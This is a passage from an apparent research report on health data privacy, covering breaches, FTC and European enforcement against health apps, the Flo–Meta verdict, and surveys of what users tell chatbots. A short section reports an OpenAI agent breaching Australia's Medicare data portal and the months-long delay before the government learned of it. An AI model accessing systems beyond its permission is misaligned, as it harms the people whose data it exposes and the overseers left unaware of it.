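No such sale has happened yet, but it remains a risk. The closest precedent is the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 after a breach exposed data on about 6.9 million customers. A court let a non-profit led by the company's co-founder buy the business, including its customers' genetic data, on the promise that it would keep to the existing privacy policy. A less sympathetic buyer might have offered more. When Vastaamo went bankrupt, the firm that took over its staff and services did not take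 the patient database.

### AI systems as intruders

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The delay is as troubling as the breach, because the company whose agent breached the portal also had to report it.

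People using AI agents to carry out attacks are a more common threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Those figures cover every kind of organisation, and many of the breaches had no known link to AI.

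The British agency also found that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new, and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This fits the health cases. Kivimäki found Vastaamo's server in 2018 by scanning for weak passwords, and an AI agent can run the same search at any hour for very little money. A small app company with an open database used to have some chance of going unnoticed, but it should no longer count on that.

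### What the record leaves out

Every case in this section became public because a blackmailer, researcher, reporter or company disclosed it, so a theft in which the data was sold quietly would not appear. Vastaamo's patients might still not know about the breach if Kivimäki had never written to the company, since it had already kept quiet for 18 months.

Official breach lists are also more complete for HIPAA organisations than for apps outside HIPAA. HHS publishes the larger breaches that HIPAA organisations report, including the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a payments company, which affected about 190 million people. This difference makes it unsafe to conclude that hospitals and insurers protect data worse than app companies do, even though they have had the biggest known thefts.

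The number of people at risk is also unknown. Calculating a breach rate would require knowing how many health apps and chatbots are in use, how many users each has and how many have had a breach. Only the last figure is even partly public. Researchers who find an open database tend to report the number of messages, files or accounts, not the number of people. One person can have several accounts, and most of the 300 million messages in Chat & Ask AI were presumably not about health.

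None of the five large health products that launched in early 2026 appears to have had a publicly reported breach, but OpenAI, which makes one of them, has had user data exposed. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. In November 2025 hackers broke into Mixpanel, an analytics firm whose tracker OpenAI used on its developer site, and took names and email addresses but no conversations.

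The health products' clean record is also short. American adults have been able to connect their health records to ChatGPT for only a little over four months. At the same point after the theft at Vastaamo, the company had only just had reason to suspect it, and its patients would not learn of it for another year and a half.

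## Enforcement actions and privacy lawsuits

Regulators and courts can demand evidence that outside researchers can't get, including a company's emails, contracts and source code, and its staff's testimony under oath. An audit may show that an app contacted Facebook, but a lawsuit can establish which of the users' answers Facebook received and why it wanted them.

Most companies settle before a judge or jury tests the allegations, usually without admitting wrongdoing. Regulators also choose which companies to pursue, and in the United States they tend to pick those that broke a clear promise, because deception is easiest to prove. The cases are therefore good evidence of how a practice works but not of how common it is.

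### The FTC's cases against health apps

The table lists five cases that the FTC brought against health apps and online clinics. The promises and recipients are as the FTC alleged. All five companies settled.

| Company | What it promised | Who received data | Payment | What the order bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flo, period tracker (2021) | To keep health data private and use it only to run the app | Facebook, Google, AppsFlyer, Flurry | None | Sharing health data without explicit consent |
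| GoodRx, drug discounts (2023) | Not to share personal health information | Facebook, Google, Criteo, Branch, Twilio | $1.5 million | Sharing health data for advertising |
| BetterHelp, online therapy (2023) | To use health data only for limited purposes, such as counselling | Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo, Pinterest | $7.8 million | Sharing health data for advertising, or personal data for retargeting |
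| Premom, ovulation tracker (2023) | Not to share health data without users' knowledge or consent | Google, AppsFlyer and two Chinese analytics firms | $100,000, plus $100,000 to two states and Washington, DC | Sharing health data for advertising |
| Cerebral, online psychiatry (2024) | "Safe, secure, and discreet" care | LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok | Just over $7 million | Using health data for most advertising |

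According to the FTC (2021), Flo disclosed health data from millions of users. Flo had to notify those users, submit to an independent privacy review and tell the recipients to destroy the data. The recipients were not parties to the case, so the order could not force them to comply. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* describes Flo's duty to contact them as a duty to "ask".

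Flo paid nothing because first violations of the FTC Act usually carry no fine. Two FTC commissioners thought the agency should also have applied its Health Breach Notification Rule. The FTC first enforced that rule in its case against GoodRx, more than 13 years after adopting it.

Endpoints News' *FTC makes an example of GoodRx* reported that GoodRx had promised in 2017 not to share sensitive health information. The FTC found that the company told advertising companies which medicines its users took and which conditions they had. GoodRx had to direct those companies to delete the data, according to WilmerHale's *FTC brings first of its kind enforcement action against GoodRx* (2023). The $1.5 million penalty equals the maximum fine for about 30 violations of the rule. More than 55 million people had used GoodRx or visited its website since 2017, according to The Record's *GoodRx to pay $1.5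 million fine for sharing customer health info*.

The $7.8 million BetterHelp paid under its FTC order went towards partial refunds, which CyberScoop described as the first in a health data case. About 800,000 people were eligible, so the average refund was under $10. The order also requires a schedule for deleting data and a privacy programme, according to IAPP's *FTC finalizes $7.8M order against BetterHelp over sensitive data sharing* (2023).

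Cerebral's total overstates its privacy penalty because about $5.1 million of it was refunds for customers who had struggled to cancel their subscriptions. The FTC set a civil penalty of $10 million but collected only $2 million because the company could not pay the rest.

### How BetterHelp turned its clients into an advertising audience

People who wanted a BetterHelp therapist first filled in a questionnaire, which asked about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and gave their name, email address and date of birth. The FTC alleged that the company promised at several points in the sign-up process to keep this information private. It then used the information to find more customers, in roughly four steps:

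1. BetterHelp hashed its clients' email addresses, which means turning each one into a fixed string of characters, and uploaded the strings to Facebook.
2. Facebook hashed its own users' addresses in the same way and looked for matches. Hashing hides an address from a stranger, but not from a company that already has it.
3. The matched accounts became a list, which Facebook calls a custom audience. BetterHelp could advertise to the people on it or to their friends.
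4. Facebook looked for other users who resembled the people on the list and showed them BetterHelp's advertisements too.

In 2017 BetterHelp uploaded the email addresses of nearly 2 million current and former clients for advertisements that encouraged their Facebook friends to try the service, according to SC Media. Between 2018 and 2020 it used people's email addresses and the fact that they had been in therapy before to have Facebook find similar users. According to The Independent, the FTC said this campaign brought in tens of thousands of new paying customers and millions of dollars in revenue.

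A tracker lets Facebook identify visitors without an upload. When someone opens the questionnaire, code on the page reports the visit to Facebook with a cookie or an advertising identifier, which Facebook matches to an account. If the visitor gives up halfway, BetterHelp can pay to show them an advertisement the next day, a practice called retargeting.

Being on the list was sensitive information even without a diagnosis, because everyone on it had sought counselling. According to the FTC's complaint, BetterHelp had left most decisions about Facebook to a junior analyst who had just finished college and had never worked in marketing. That looks more like neglect than a plan, though the activity was very profitable. BetterHelp replied that its practices were standard in the industry and that settling was not an admission of wrongdoing.

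The FTC alleged that in 2019 GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and high blood pressure. GoodRx allegedly uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook and targeted them with health advertisements.

### The Flo lawsuit and the verdict against Meta

Flo's users also sued in federal court in San Francisco over data they had entered between November 2016 and February 2019. The case against Meta, Facebook's owner, reached a jury in 2025. Few privacy cases get that far, so the public evidence is unusually detailed. Judge James Donato summarised it in the *Amended Order re Post-Trial Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

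Serge Egelman, a computer scientist at Berkeley who testified for the users, ran old versions of the Flo app and recorded their traffic. Every new user had to complete a short survey. Each time she tapped "Next", Flo's code recorded the question and her answer and passed them to the Facebook SDK, a bundle of ready-made code that Meta wrote. The SDK sent them to Meta's servers.

If a 31-year-old woman told the app that she wanted to get pregnant and entered the dates of her last period, the app sent Meta her goal and age, but replaced the dates with "known" or "unknown". When the calendar opened, the app also sent the day of her cycle and whether her fertile days had passed, which is arguably more revealing than the dates. The SDK added identifiers that let Meta match this data to her Facebook profile, and it collected them even from women who had no profile.

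The FTC's order required Flo to tell users that information about their periods and pregnancies had gone to the analytics divisions of Facebook and other companies, but not to their social media divisions. Donato concluded from the trial evidence that Meta wanted the data for advertising. Both accounts may be accurate about which division received the data first, but Flo's 2021 notice would have reassured readers more than the later evidence justified.

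Meta called the users' claims false. According to HIPAA Journal, it argued that its terms prohibit developers from sending health information and that any such data reached it because developers broke those terms. This argument has some merit, since Flo chose which events to log and what to call them. Even Egelman said that using other companies' SDKs is good practice if the developer checks what they do. But Meta's own code collected the identifiers, and Meta presented no further evidence after the users' lawyers finished. On 1 August 2025, after about three hours of deliberation, the jurors unanimously found that Meta had eavesdropped on or recorded the users' communications without consent, violating the California Invasion of Privacy Act. In September, Donato refused to overturn the verdict.

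The users' claim against Flo went less well. They relied partly on California's medical confidentiality act, and Donato said during the trial that their evidence did not meet its definitions of a patient, a health care provider or medical information. Law360's *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc* dates his comment to 30 July, and Flo settled the next day. California did not explicitly add reproductive health apps to the act until 2023, so a similar claim about newer data might succeed.

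### What the users will receive

The California law that Meta violated sets damages at $5,000, and the users' lawyers asked for that sum for each class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). They estimated that up to 1.6 million people might claim, which would bring the total to $8 billion. Donato indicated that he favoured their plan, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). The sum was still undecided in August 2026, and Dinzeo and Swift (2026) put the likely maximum at $6 billion in *Meta’s litigation bill mounts; next legal hit could reach $6 billion*. Meta has been preparing an appeal since September 2025, according to Grande (2025) in *Meta Set To Appeal Flo Privacy Verdict As Users Seek Billions*.

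Digital Health's *Meta found liable for using period-tracking data from Flo Health* (2025) repeated a much larger estimate of $190 billion, based on 38 million women. But the class that won against Meta includes only Flo users who lived in California, a state with about 39 million people in total.

The other defendants settled for far less. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App's $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026) reported that Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million to a class of roughly 12 million people. A settlement with the analytics firm Flurry brought the total to $59.5 million. Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal* reported that on 29 October 2026 Donato said he would approve the settlements but cut the lawyers' $19 million fee request by 5% because they were taking money from consumers. If all 12 million people had filed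 claims, each would get about $3.50. Most people never file, so those who did will get more.

Google, Flo and Flurry deny that they shared or received health information or broke any law, according to the class notice published by Open Class Actions. In this case, a jury made a finding only about Meta.

### Tracker lawsuits after Flo

The Flo verdict came amid hundreds of class actions over trackers on health websites and apps, by HIPAA Journal's count. Hospitals have paid some of the larger settlements, including $12.2 million from the Midwestern hospital group Advocate Aurora Health in 2023. Around the start of November 2026, another California federal judge certified four classes of Facebook users who accuse Meta of collecting their health information from healthcare providers' websites, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*. Certification only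 lets the users sue as a group.

Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* notes that a jury's verdict sets no precedent for other courts. But the same reasoning could easily extend to chatbots. The law protects a "confidential communication", and the jury accepted that answering an app's survey was one. A typed conversation about symptoms seems a stronger example. Audits this year found that some chatbot websites sent users' messages to Microsoft or Google. If sued, those websites would have to argue that users had consented, or that the recipient was merely a tool of the website. Courts have divided on the second argument.

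Companies object that California wrote this law in 1967 to address telephone eavesdropping, and that $5,000 is out of proportion to the harm of a tracker reporting a cycle day. The state senate passed a bill in 2025 to exempt ordinary commercial uses, but the assembly did not take it up that year.

### State regulators and HIPAA

State attorneys general have also brought a few cases. In 2020, California's attorney general settled with Glow, a fertility app, for $250,000 over security flaws that could have let strangers see users' medical information. The state relied partly on its medical confidentiality act, the same law under which Flo's users had difficulty at trial. Because Glow settled, no judge ruled on whether the act covered it.

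A 2025 California case against the health website Healthline more closely resembles the privacy problem with chatbots. The attorney general alleged that Healthline shared with advertisers the titles of articles people had read, including titles suggesting the reader had just received a diagnosis. Healthline paid $1.55 million and agreed to stop sharing such titles. Many chatbot sites also send conversation titles to trackers, and these describe a person's situation more exactly than an article title can.

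Washington's My Health My Data Act has led to little enforcement or litigation so far. The first lawsuit under it, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerns location data that Amazon's advertising code collected inside other companies' apps.

HHS does not appear to have fined anyone over a tracker. Its published penalties mostly concern hacking, stolen devices and clinics that would not give patients their records. It issued guidance warning hospitals about trackers in December 2022, and in July 2023 it and the FTC wrote to about 130 hospitals and telehealth companies. In June 2024 a federal judge in Texas struck down the part of the guidance that covered public web pages, where visitors have not logged in. Using the state's power to enforce HIPAA, New York's attorney general obtained $300,000 from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital in 2023 over trackers on its website.

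### European decisions

European regulators can fine a company for using health data without a valid exception under the GDPR, even if the company has kept the promises in its privacy policy. They can therefore act against companies that an American regulator might have to leave alone.

In 2023 the French regulator fined Doctissimo, a popular health website, €380,000 for violations that included collecting answers to health quizzes without explicit consent. In 2024 Swedish regulators fined two pharmacy chains because Meta's tracker had sent Meta data about their online customers. Apoteket was fined 37 million kronor (about €3.2 million) and Apohem 8 million. Apoteket had switched on an extra matching feature without realising what it would send. Norway's regulator examined six websites in 2025 and fined one, a helpline for children, 250,000 kroner (a little over €20,000) over its trackers.

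Finland fined Yliopiston Apteekki, the University Pharmacy, €1.1 million in 2025 over trackers in its online shop that could reveal to Google and Meta which medicines people looked at. That is almost twice Vastaamo's fine, but GDPR fines depend partly on a company's turnover, so the amounts don't reliably show how much harm each company did.

### Few cases about AI health chatbots

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the American company Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through Replika, its AI companion. People use Replika for emotional support, and the authority was concerned about children and emotionally fragile users. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million because the company had no valid legal basis for its processing, an inadequate privacy policy, and no working age checks, although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority opened a separate inquiry into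 how Luka trains its model.

The Italian authority also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for not reporting the 2023 bug that exposed chat titles. OpenAI challenged the fine in court, so the authority's findings should not be treated as settled.

American regulators have mostly sought information from companies. In August 2025 the Texas attorney general opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that present themselves as mental health support, and also raised the use of conversations for advertising. In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they run companion chatbots and what they do with personal information from conversations. Neither action is a finding of wrongdoing. The private lawsuit *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in July 2026, includes a privacy claim but mainly concerns medical advice.

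No American regulator appears to have penalised a company over the privacy of health conversations with an AI chatbot. This is only weak evidence that the companies behave well, because enforcement is slow. Flo's users entered their data between 2016 and 2019, the FTC acted in 2021, a jury reached a verdict in 2025, and the damages were still undecided in August 2026. At that pace, a violation by one of the health products launched this year might reach a court in the early 2030s.

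In 2022 the FTC settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms it had built with the data. Losing a model this way could cost a chatbot company far more than a fine, although a regulator seems unlikely to order the destruction of a general model used by hundreds of millions of people.

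### Do the penalties deter companies?

Most of these payments are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. The table uses 2022 revenue for GoodRx and BetterHelp, and 2025 revenue for Google's parent company and Meta.

| Payment | People affected | Per person | Share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoodRx to the FTC, $1.5 million | Over 55 million users and visitors | Under 3 cents | 0.2% |
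| BetterHelp to the FTC, $7.8 million | Over 7 million | About $1.10 | 0.8% |
| Google to Flo users, $48 million | About 12 million | $4 | 0.01% |
| Meta to Flo users, possibly $6 billion | About 1.2 million, at $5,000 each | $5,000 | 3% |

The FTC said BetterHelp had earned "millions of dollars" from its advertising, so the payment may not have cancelled out the gain. Meta's bill could be far larger because California law fixes a sum for each person and lets users sue. Juries applying a state law can award even more. In October 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading users about privacy, in a case that grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal and did not concern health data (Compton, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $25B after jury finds it misled users*). Meta plans to appeal, and appeal courts often reduce awards of this size.

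Besides any initial fine, an FTC order deters further violations because it normally lasts 20 years and a company that breaks it faces civil penalties for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its 2012 order, so a second offence by GoodRx or BetterHelp could cost far more than the first. This gives a handful of companies a strong reason to be careful but does not directly affect the thousands of others.

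The companies often changed their practices before any regulator made them. Bad publicity seems to work faster than the law, at least on companies that depend on users' trust. After a press report in 2020, three years before the FTC's order, GoodRx pledged to stop sharing data with Facebook and gave users a way to delete their data. Flo stopped sending users' health events to Facebook within days of a *Wall Street Journal* article in February 2019.

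Orders also leave gaps. The mismatch between Flo's App Store label and its privacy policy dates from 2023, two years after the FTC's order. Flo added an anonymous mode in 2022, a real improvement, but probably more because the Supreme Court had just ended the constitutional right to abortion than because of the order. Google and Flo have since announced a multi-year partnership. Google told TechRadar that its AI health coach asks users for explicit consent (*'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*). Flo's FTC order also requires it to tell users who will receive their health data, and for what purpose, before sharing it.

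Georgiou and colleagues audited therapy and coaching apps more than three years after the BetterHelp case and still found trackers in all of them. Nobody ran the same audit on the same apps before 2023, so the results cannot show whether data sharing has fallen. They do suggest that many developers either have not heard of these cases or do not expect to face one themselves.

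## What users think, expect and do

Whether a company has misled people about their health data depends partly on what they expected to happen to it. Researchers have studied this with polls, interviews, experiments and chat logs that users donated. Some people clearly worry about privacy and tell chatbots about their health anyway, for several reasons. They are a smaller group than the headline figures suggest, although the results are usually summarized as if this were true of people in general.

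### Polls on concern and comfort

The health policy research organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults between 24 February and 2 March. It found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of these, 41% had given an AI tool personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes, or 13% of all adults. Most adults (77%) were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about the privacy of medical information that people give to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had given some themselves.

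The 77% includes the two-thirds of adults who had not used AI for health at all, so these figures don't show that most people ignore their own worries. About 8% of adults were concerned and had shared medical information, and about 3% were "very concerned" and had shared it. Both estimates are rough. Fewer than 200 people in the sample had shared anything, so the margin of error on the 65% is probably about nine points.

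Concern was 12 points lower among people who had shared information than among adults as a whole. Concern may keep some people from sharing, or people may worry less after sharing something and seeing no harm. KFF surveyed each person only once, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The 13% probably also undercounts people who have revealed something about their health. In the same poll, 27% of adults had asked AI about symptoms or health conditions. Someone who types "I've had blood in my urine since Tuesday" has disclosed a medical fact without sharing a document.

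In June, Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation in Washington, surveyed 3,488 adults and asked the 1,306 who used chatbots for health how comfortable they would be sharing personal health information with one. The table compares their answers, which appear more relaxed, with those of the people in KFF's poll who had already shared medical information.

| | KFF: people who had shared medical information | Pew: people who use chatbots for health |
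|---|---|---|
| Most relaxed | About 35% not concerned | 29% extremely or very comfortable |
| In the middle | 40% somewhat concerned | 42% somewhat comfortable |
| Most worried | 25% very concerned | 25% not too or not at all comfortable |

The rows match closely, though this may be partly chance because the two groups differ. Whether most users appear concerned or comfortable depends on how the middle row is counted. KFF counts its middle group as concerned, which brings the concerned share to 65%. Counting Pew's middle group as comfortable would give a comfortable majority of 71%. In its summary, Pew called these users "split".

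The wording also affects the answers. Most people will say they are somewhat concerned about medical privacy if a pollster raises it, and a person can be both somewhat concerned and somewhat comfortable. KFF asked about information that people in general give to AI tools, while Pew asked respondents about their own. Pew also asked only people who already used chatbots for health, 94% of whom found the answers at least somewhat helpful.

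Use has grown despite people's concerns. In a separate poll that KFF (2026) published in June, 29% of adults said they used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

Comparable national polls from other countries are scarce, and the nearest evidence comes from academic surveys whose participants do not represent a whole population. In China, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 846 people try a health chatbot the researchers had set up, and about three-quarters were inclined to use such a service. In Britain, Malki and colleagues (2025) surveyed chatbot users and found that few used the privacy settings available to them. Many also misunderstood what happens when they delete data or opt out of training.

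### What people believe about their conversations

Polls with fixed answers show how many people are concerned but not what concerns them. In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025). They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

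Seven of the 21 participants believed that HIPAA or similar laws protected these conversations. One had signed confidentiality papers with every therapist she had seen, and assumed she had agreed to something similar when she accepted ChatGPT's terms. HIPAA does not cover consumer chatbots, but her mistake is understandable because the law does cover therapists who bill insurers.

Seven out of 21 is an unreliable estimate of how common the belief is. Even if the participants were a random sample of users, the true share could be between about 17% and 55%. They were not a random sample, because Kwesi's team recruited them all from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. No national poll appears to have included the question.

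Seventeen participants had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their conversations, and thirteen had never read their chatbot's privacy policy. Thirteen worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders might see their chats, and five worried about hackers. In the enforcement cases against health apps, the outsiders that got users' data were mostly advertising and analytics firms. People who worry about employers may therefore see little reason to object to trackers.

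Some participants considered what they said about their feelings less sensitive than financial data. Kwesi and colleagues call this "intangible vulnerability" but do not report how many participants held this view. One man was reassured that ChatGPT did not have his financial information. Another talked to a chatbot about his weight because he did not want to burden his wife, and thought that anyone who stole the conversation would be disappointed. Their view is partly reasonable, because a thief can spend a stolen card number at once, but the Vastaamo thief needed only therapy records to demand money from patients.

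In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed a similar group over six months. They interviewed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks, and some joined focus groups or final interviews. Most participants had started with work, study or planning and drifted into personal matters without deciding to, and one could not remember how the personal use had begun. This matters for privacy because someone who chose a chatbot and its settings to draft emails may never reconsider them when they start discussing a divorce.

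Many of these participants described the chatbot as private, but mostly meant that it would not judge them or tell their friends. One pointed out that someone else who logged into their accounts could read all their questions and learn the fears behind them.

Interviews like these can show that some people hold a belief and how they reason from it. Kwesi's team heard no new themes after the seventeenth interview, so it probably found most of the common themes among people like its participants. It did not check participants' accounts of what they typed against chat logs.

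### Users' own precautions

Ten of Kwesi's 21 participants tried to protect their privacy. Most left out names, dates and other identifying details. One, aged between 65 and 74, asked the chatbot to treat her problems as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. Four used technical measures, such as opting out of having their messages used for training, muting a laptop's microphone, or running an ad blocker and a VPN, which hides a user's internet address.

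These measures vary in how well they address the risk. Turning off training stops the company from training on a user's chats, if it keeps its word. A VPN doesn't hide the text or the account name attached to it from the company, and muting the microphone doesn't protect typed messages.

Several of Vecchione's participants chose Claude over ChatGPT because of Anthropic's privacy terms at the time. Anthropic could change those terms, and in 2025 it began asking consumer users to let it train on their chats. Other participants used temporary chats or services that need no account, although the 2025 court order made OpenAI keep temporary chats too.

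AI models can infer personal traits from text that contains no names, and *Beyond PII* tested whether ordinary users can prevent this. In June and July 2025, Wang and colleagues showed 240 American adults short online comments written by an AI model. Each comment revealed one of eight traits, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. They recognised the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Daily chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

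The researchers then revealed the trait and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's and at best 24% of those by Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details from messages.

Most people paraphrased, which usually left the clue in place. One participant changed "driving people around" to "giving people rides", and the model still concluded that the writer was a taxi driver. Replacing a specific word with a general one worked better. Another participant hid their MBA by changing "MBA" to "degree". In a sample of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing succeeded 37% of the time and generalising 67%. The researchers had picked roughly equal numbers of successes and failures for that sample, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

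None of the eight traits was a health condition, and the comments were about invented people. Someone with epilepsy might be better at spotting clues to it in their own messages. But the researchers told participants that there was something to find, which doesn't happen in an ordinary chat. After learning what the model could infer, 28% of participants were not at all concerned about any of the four comments they saw, although they might have felt differently about their own.

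### Which kinds of sharing people accept

Polls and interviews record opinions about sharing in general, but *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of sharing change people's opinions. In this vignette experiment, 300 American ChatGPT users each read 30 short invented scenarios in which someone shared the participant's ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random, including the recipient, the country, the purpose and whether anyone had asked the user first. Participants rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate and how concerning it was.

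The table shows how much the average rating moved when one detail changed.

| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tells the user, instead of asking first | −4.2 | +2.4 |
| Someone tells the user but does not ask | −0.4 (not detectable) | +0.2 (not detectable) |
| The conversations are not anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 (not detectable) |
| Personal details stay in | −2.0 | +2.3 |
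| A big technology company receives them, instead of a hospital | +1.3 (not detectable) | +0.2 (not detectable) |
| The purpose is advertising, instead of improving the AI | −0.7 (not detectable) | +0.1 (not detectable) |
| Only health conversations, instead of all conversations | −0.4 (not detectable) | +1.3 (not detectable) |

Tran and colleagues conclude that people judge sharing by procedure (consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details) and not by who receives the data or why. In the second row, however, participants objected when they weren't told about the sharing, but gave similar ratings to being told and being asked for consent. They seem to have been reacting to secrecy more than to the lack of a choice.

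The protections also had small effects. Removing all three lowered the rating for the appropriateness of sharing by about 7.5 points in total. Even in the best case, in which a hospital asked first, made the conversations anonymous and removed personal details, sharing scored only about 41, below the neutral point of 50.

The lack of an effect for recipients is the most surprising result, but there is reason to doubt it. Tran's team split the scenarios among seven recipients, so it measured the effect of each one about half as precisely as the two-point effect of removing personal details. It could easily have missed a recipient effect of the same size.

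The second reason is that participants may not have read closely. When the researchers required pilot participants to spend at least five seconds on each scenario, the survey took notably longer, which suggests that many had been spending less. The researchers then dropped the requirement. Participants who skim 30 near-identical paragraphs will tend to miss details such as the recipient, which makes every effect look smaller than it is.

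The experiment compared health conversations with "all conversations", which include health conversations, so participants had little reason to rate the two differently. The experiment therefore does not show that people regard health chats as ordinary.

A vignette experiment is good at showing cause because it randomly assigns the details each person sees, but it shows only what changes a rating, and people may act differently. Tran's participants gave an average of 40 out of 100 to the statement that their chats would stay private, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive. Yet 47% discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 27% used it for mental health support.

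Participants were less willing to give a chatbot access to their other accounts. When offered a subscription worth $200 a month in exchange, they rated their willingness to share access to their email at 25 out of 100 on average, and to their device at 27. The researchers did not ask about medical records, but these answers suggest that many people who discuss their health with a chatbot would hesitate to connect their hospital account.

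### What people disclose in real chats

Of these sources, only chat logs record what people typed. The largest collection with figures on health information is the set of donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Hoque used to study ChatGPT's memory. Two analyses of these histories give very different impressions of how much health information people share, because one team counted conversations and the other counted messages.

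| What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Conversations with any personal health information | 21% |
| Conversations mainly about symptoms or physical state | 3.4% |
| Conversations naming a particular hospital, clinic or doctor | 1.8% |
| Conversations disclosing a stigmatised condition | 1.7% |
| Messages with any personal information | 34.5% |
| Messages about the user's physical health or a diagnosis | 1.3% |
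| Messages about the user's mental health | 0.5% |

The conversation figures come from Zaman and Hoque, who sorted each health conversation into one category. The message figures come from *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026). Donors sent about six messages per conversation on average, so if one message mentions a rash, the whole conversation counts as containing health information, but only about one in six of its messages does. Zaman and Hoque's broad count also includes background such as age, which Zaman and Garimella put in a separate category.

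The 1.7% still amounts to about 3,100 conversations on subjects such as mental illness, HIV, reproductive health or drug use. That is an average of about three per donor, though heavy users probably account for many of them. Zaman and Hoque also found 632 conversations containing a medical record number or similar identifier. They rated 5.5% of Brazilian conversations as high-risk, compared with 3.2% to 3.4% in India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They attribute the difference to long waits in Brazil's public health system, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

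Donors did not become noticeably more careful with experience. On average, 52% of a person's messages containing personal information came in the first half of their history. This does not contradict the shift towards emotional subjects that Vecchione's participants described, because Zaman and Garimella counted all kinds of personal information together, including jobs and finances.

The donors were paid volunteers willing to hand over their entire chat history, so people who guard their privacy are probably under-represented. Two-thirds were men and more than three-quarters were under 35. Donors could also have deleted their most sensitive chats before exporting the rest. The figures may therefore not hold for other users. An AI model did the sorting, but two people who checked 200 of its decisions about conversations agreed with 94% of them.

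Public collections of chats are even less suitable. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes the best-known one, WildChat, whose creators offered free chatbots to people who agreed to have their conversations published. These users were probably more technical than most, yet some still typed sensitive personal details. In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues drew 11,000 health conversations from large chat collections and found that users often left out context a clinician would want. They studied how people ask for advice, so their findings do not show whether users left out this context to protect their privacy or because they did not know it was relevant.

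The best evidence on therapy-like conversations comes from real counselling transcripts, which Wang and colleagues compared with their simulated chats. Clients disclosed about nine personal attributes per session, nearly the same number as the simulated users. This is a reasonable guess at how much people might tell a chatbot that acts as a therapist, although the clients were talking to human counsellors.

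Logs show what people disclosed but not why. They also contain no trace of the questions people decided not to ask.

### Why people share despite their concerns

One reason people use these tools despite the risks is that they need help they can't get elsewhere. Ten of Kwesi's 21 participants found professional help too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One of Vecchione's participants could afford neither $200 for therapy nor the reduced rate that BetterHelp offered. Vecchione and colleagues argue that such people have not meaningfully accepted the risks, since the alternative is often no help at all.

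This fits mental health better than health questions in general. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% the lack of a regular provider or an appointment, while 65% wanted quick or immediate information. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reported similar results from a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults, in which 27% of recent users had not wanted to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% had been unable to pay.

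Need is more common in some groups. Among KFF's users under 30, 38% said the lack of a provider or appointment was a major reason for using AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. Uninsured adults were more likely than insured adults to use AI for mental health advice (30% compared with 14%). But these pollsters asked why people used AI, not why they shared details with it despite their concerns, so the evidence linking need to disclosure comes mainly from the interviews.

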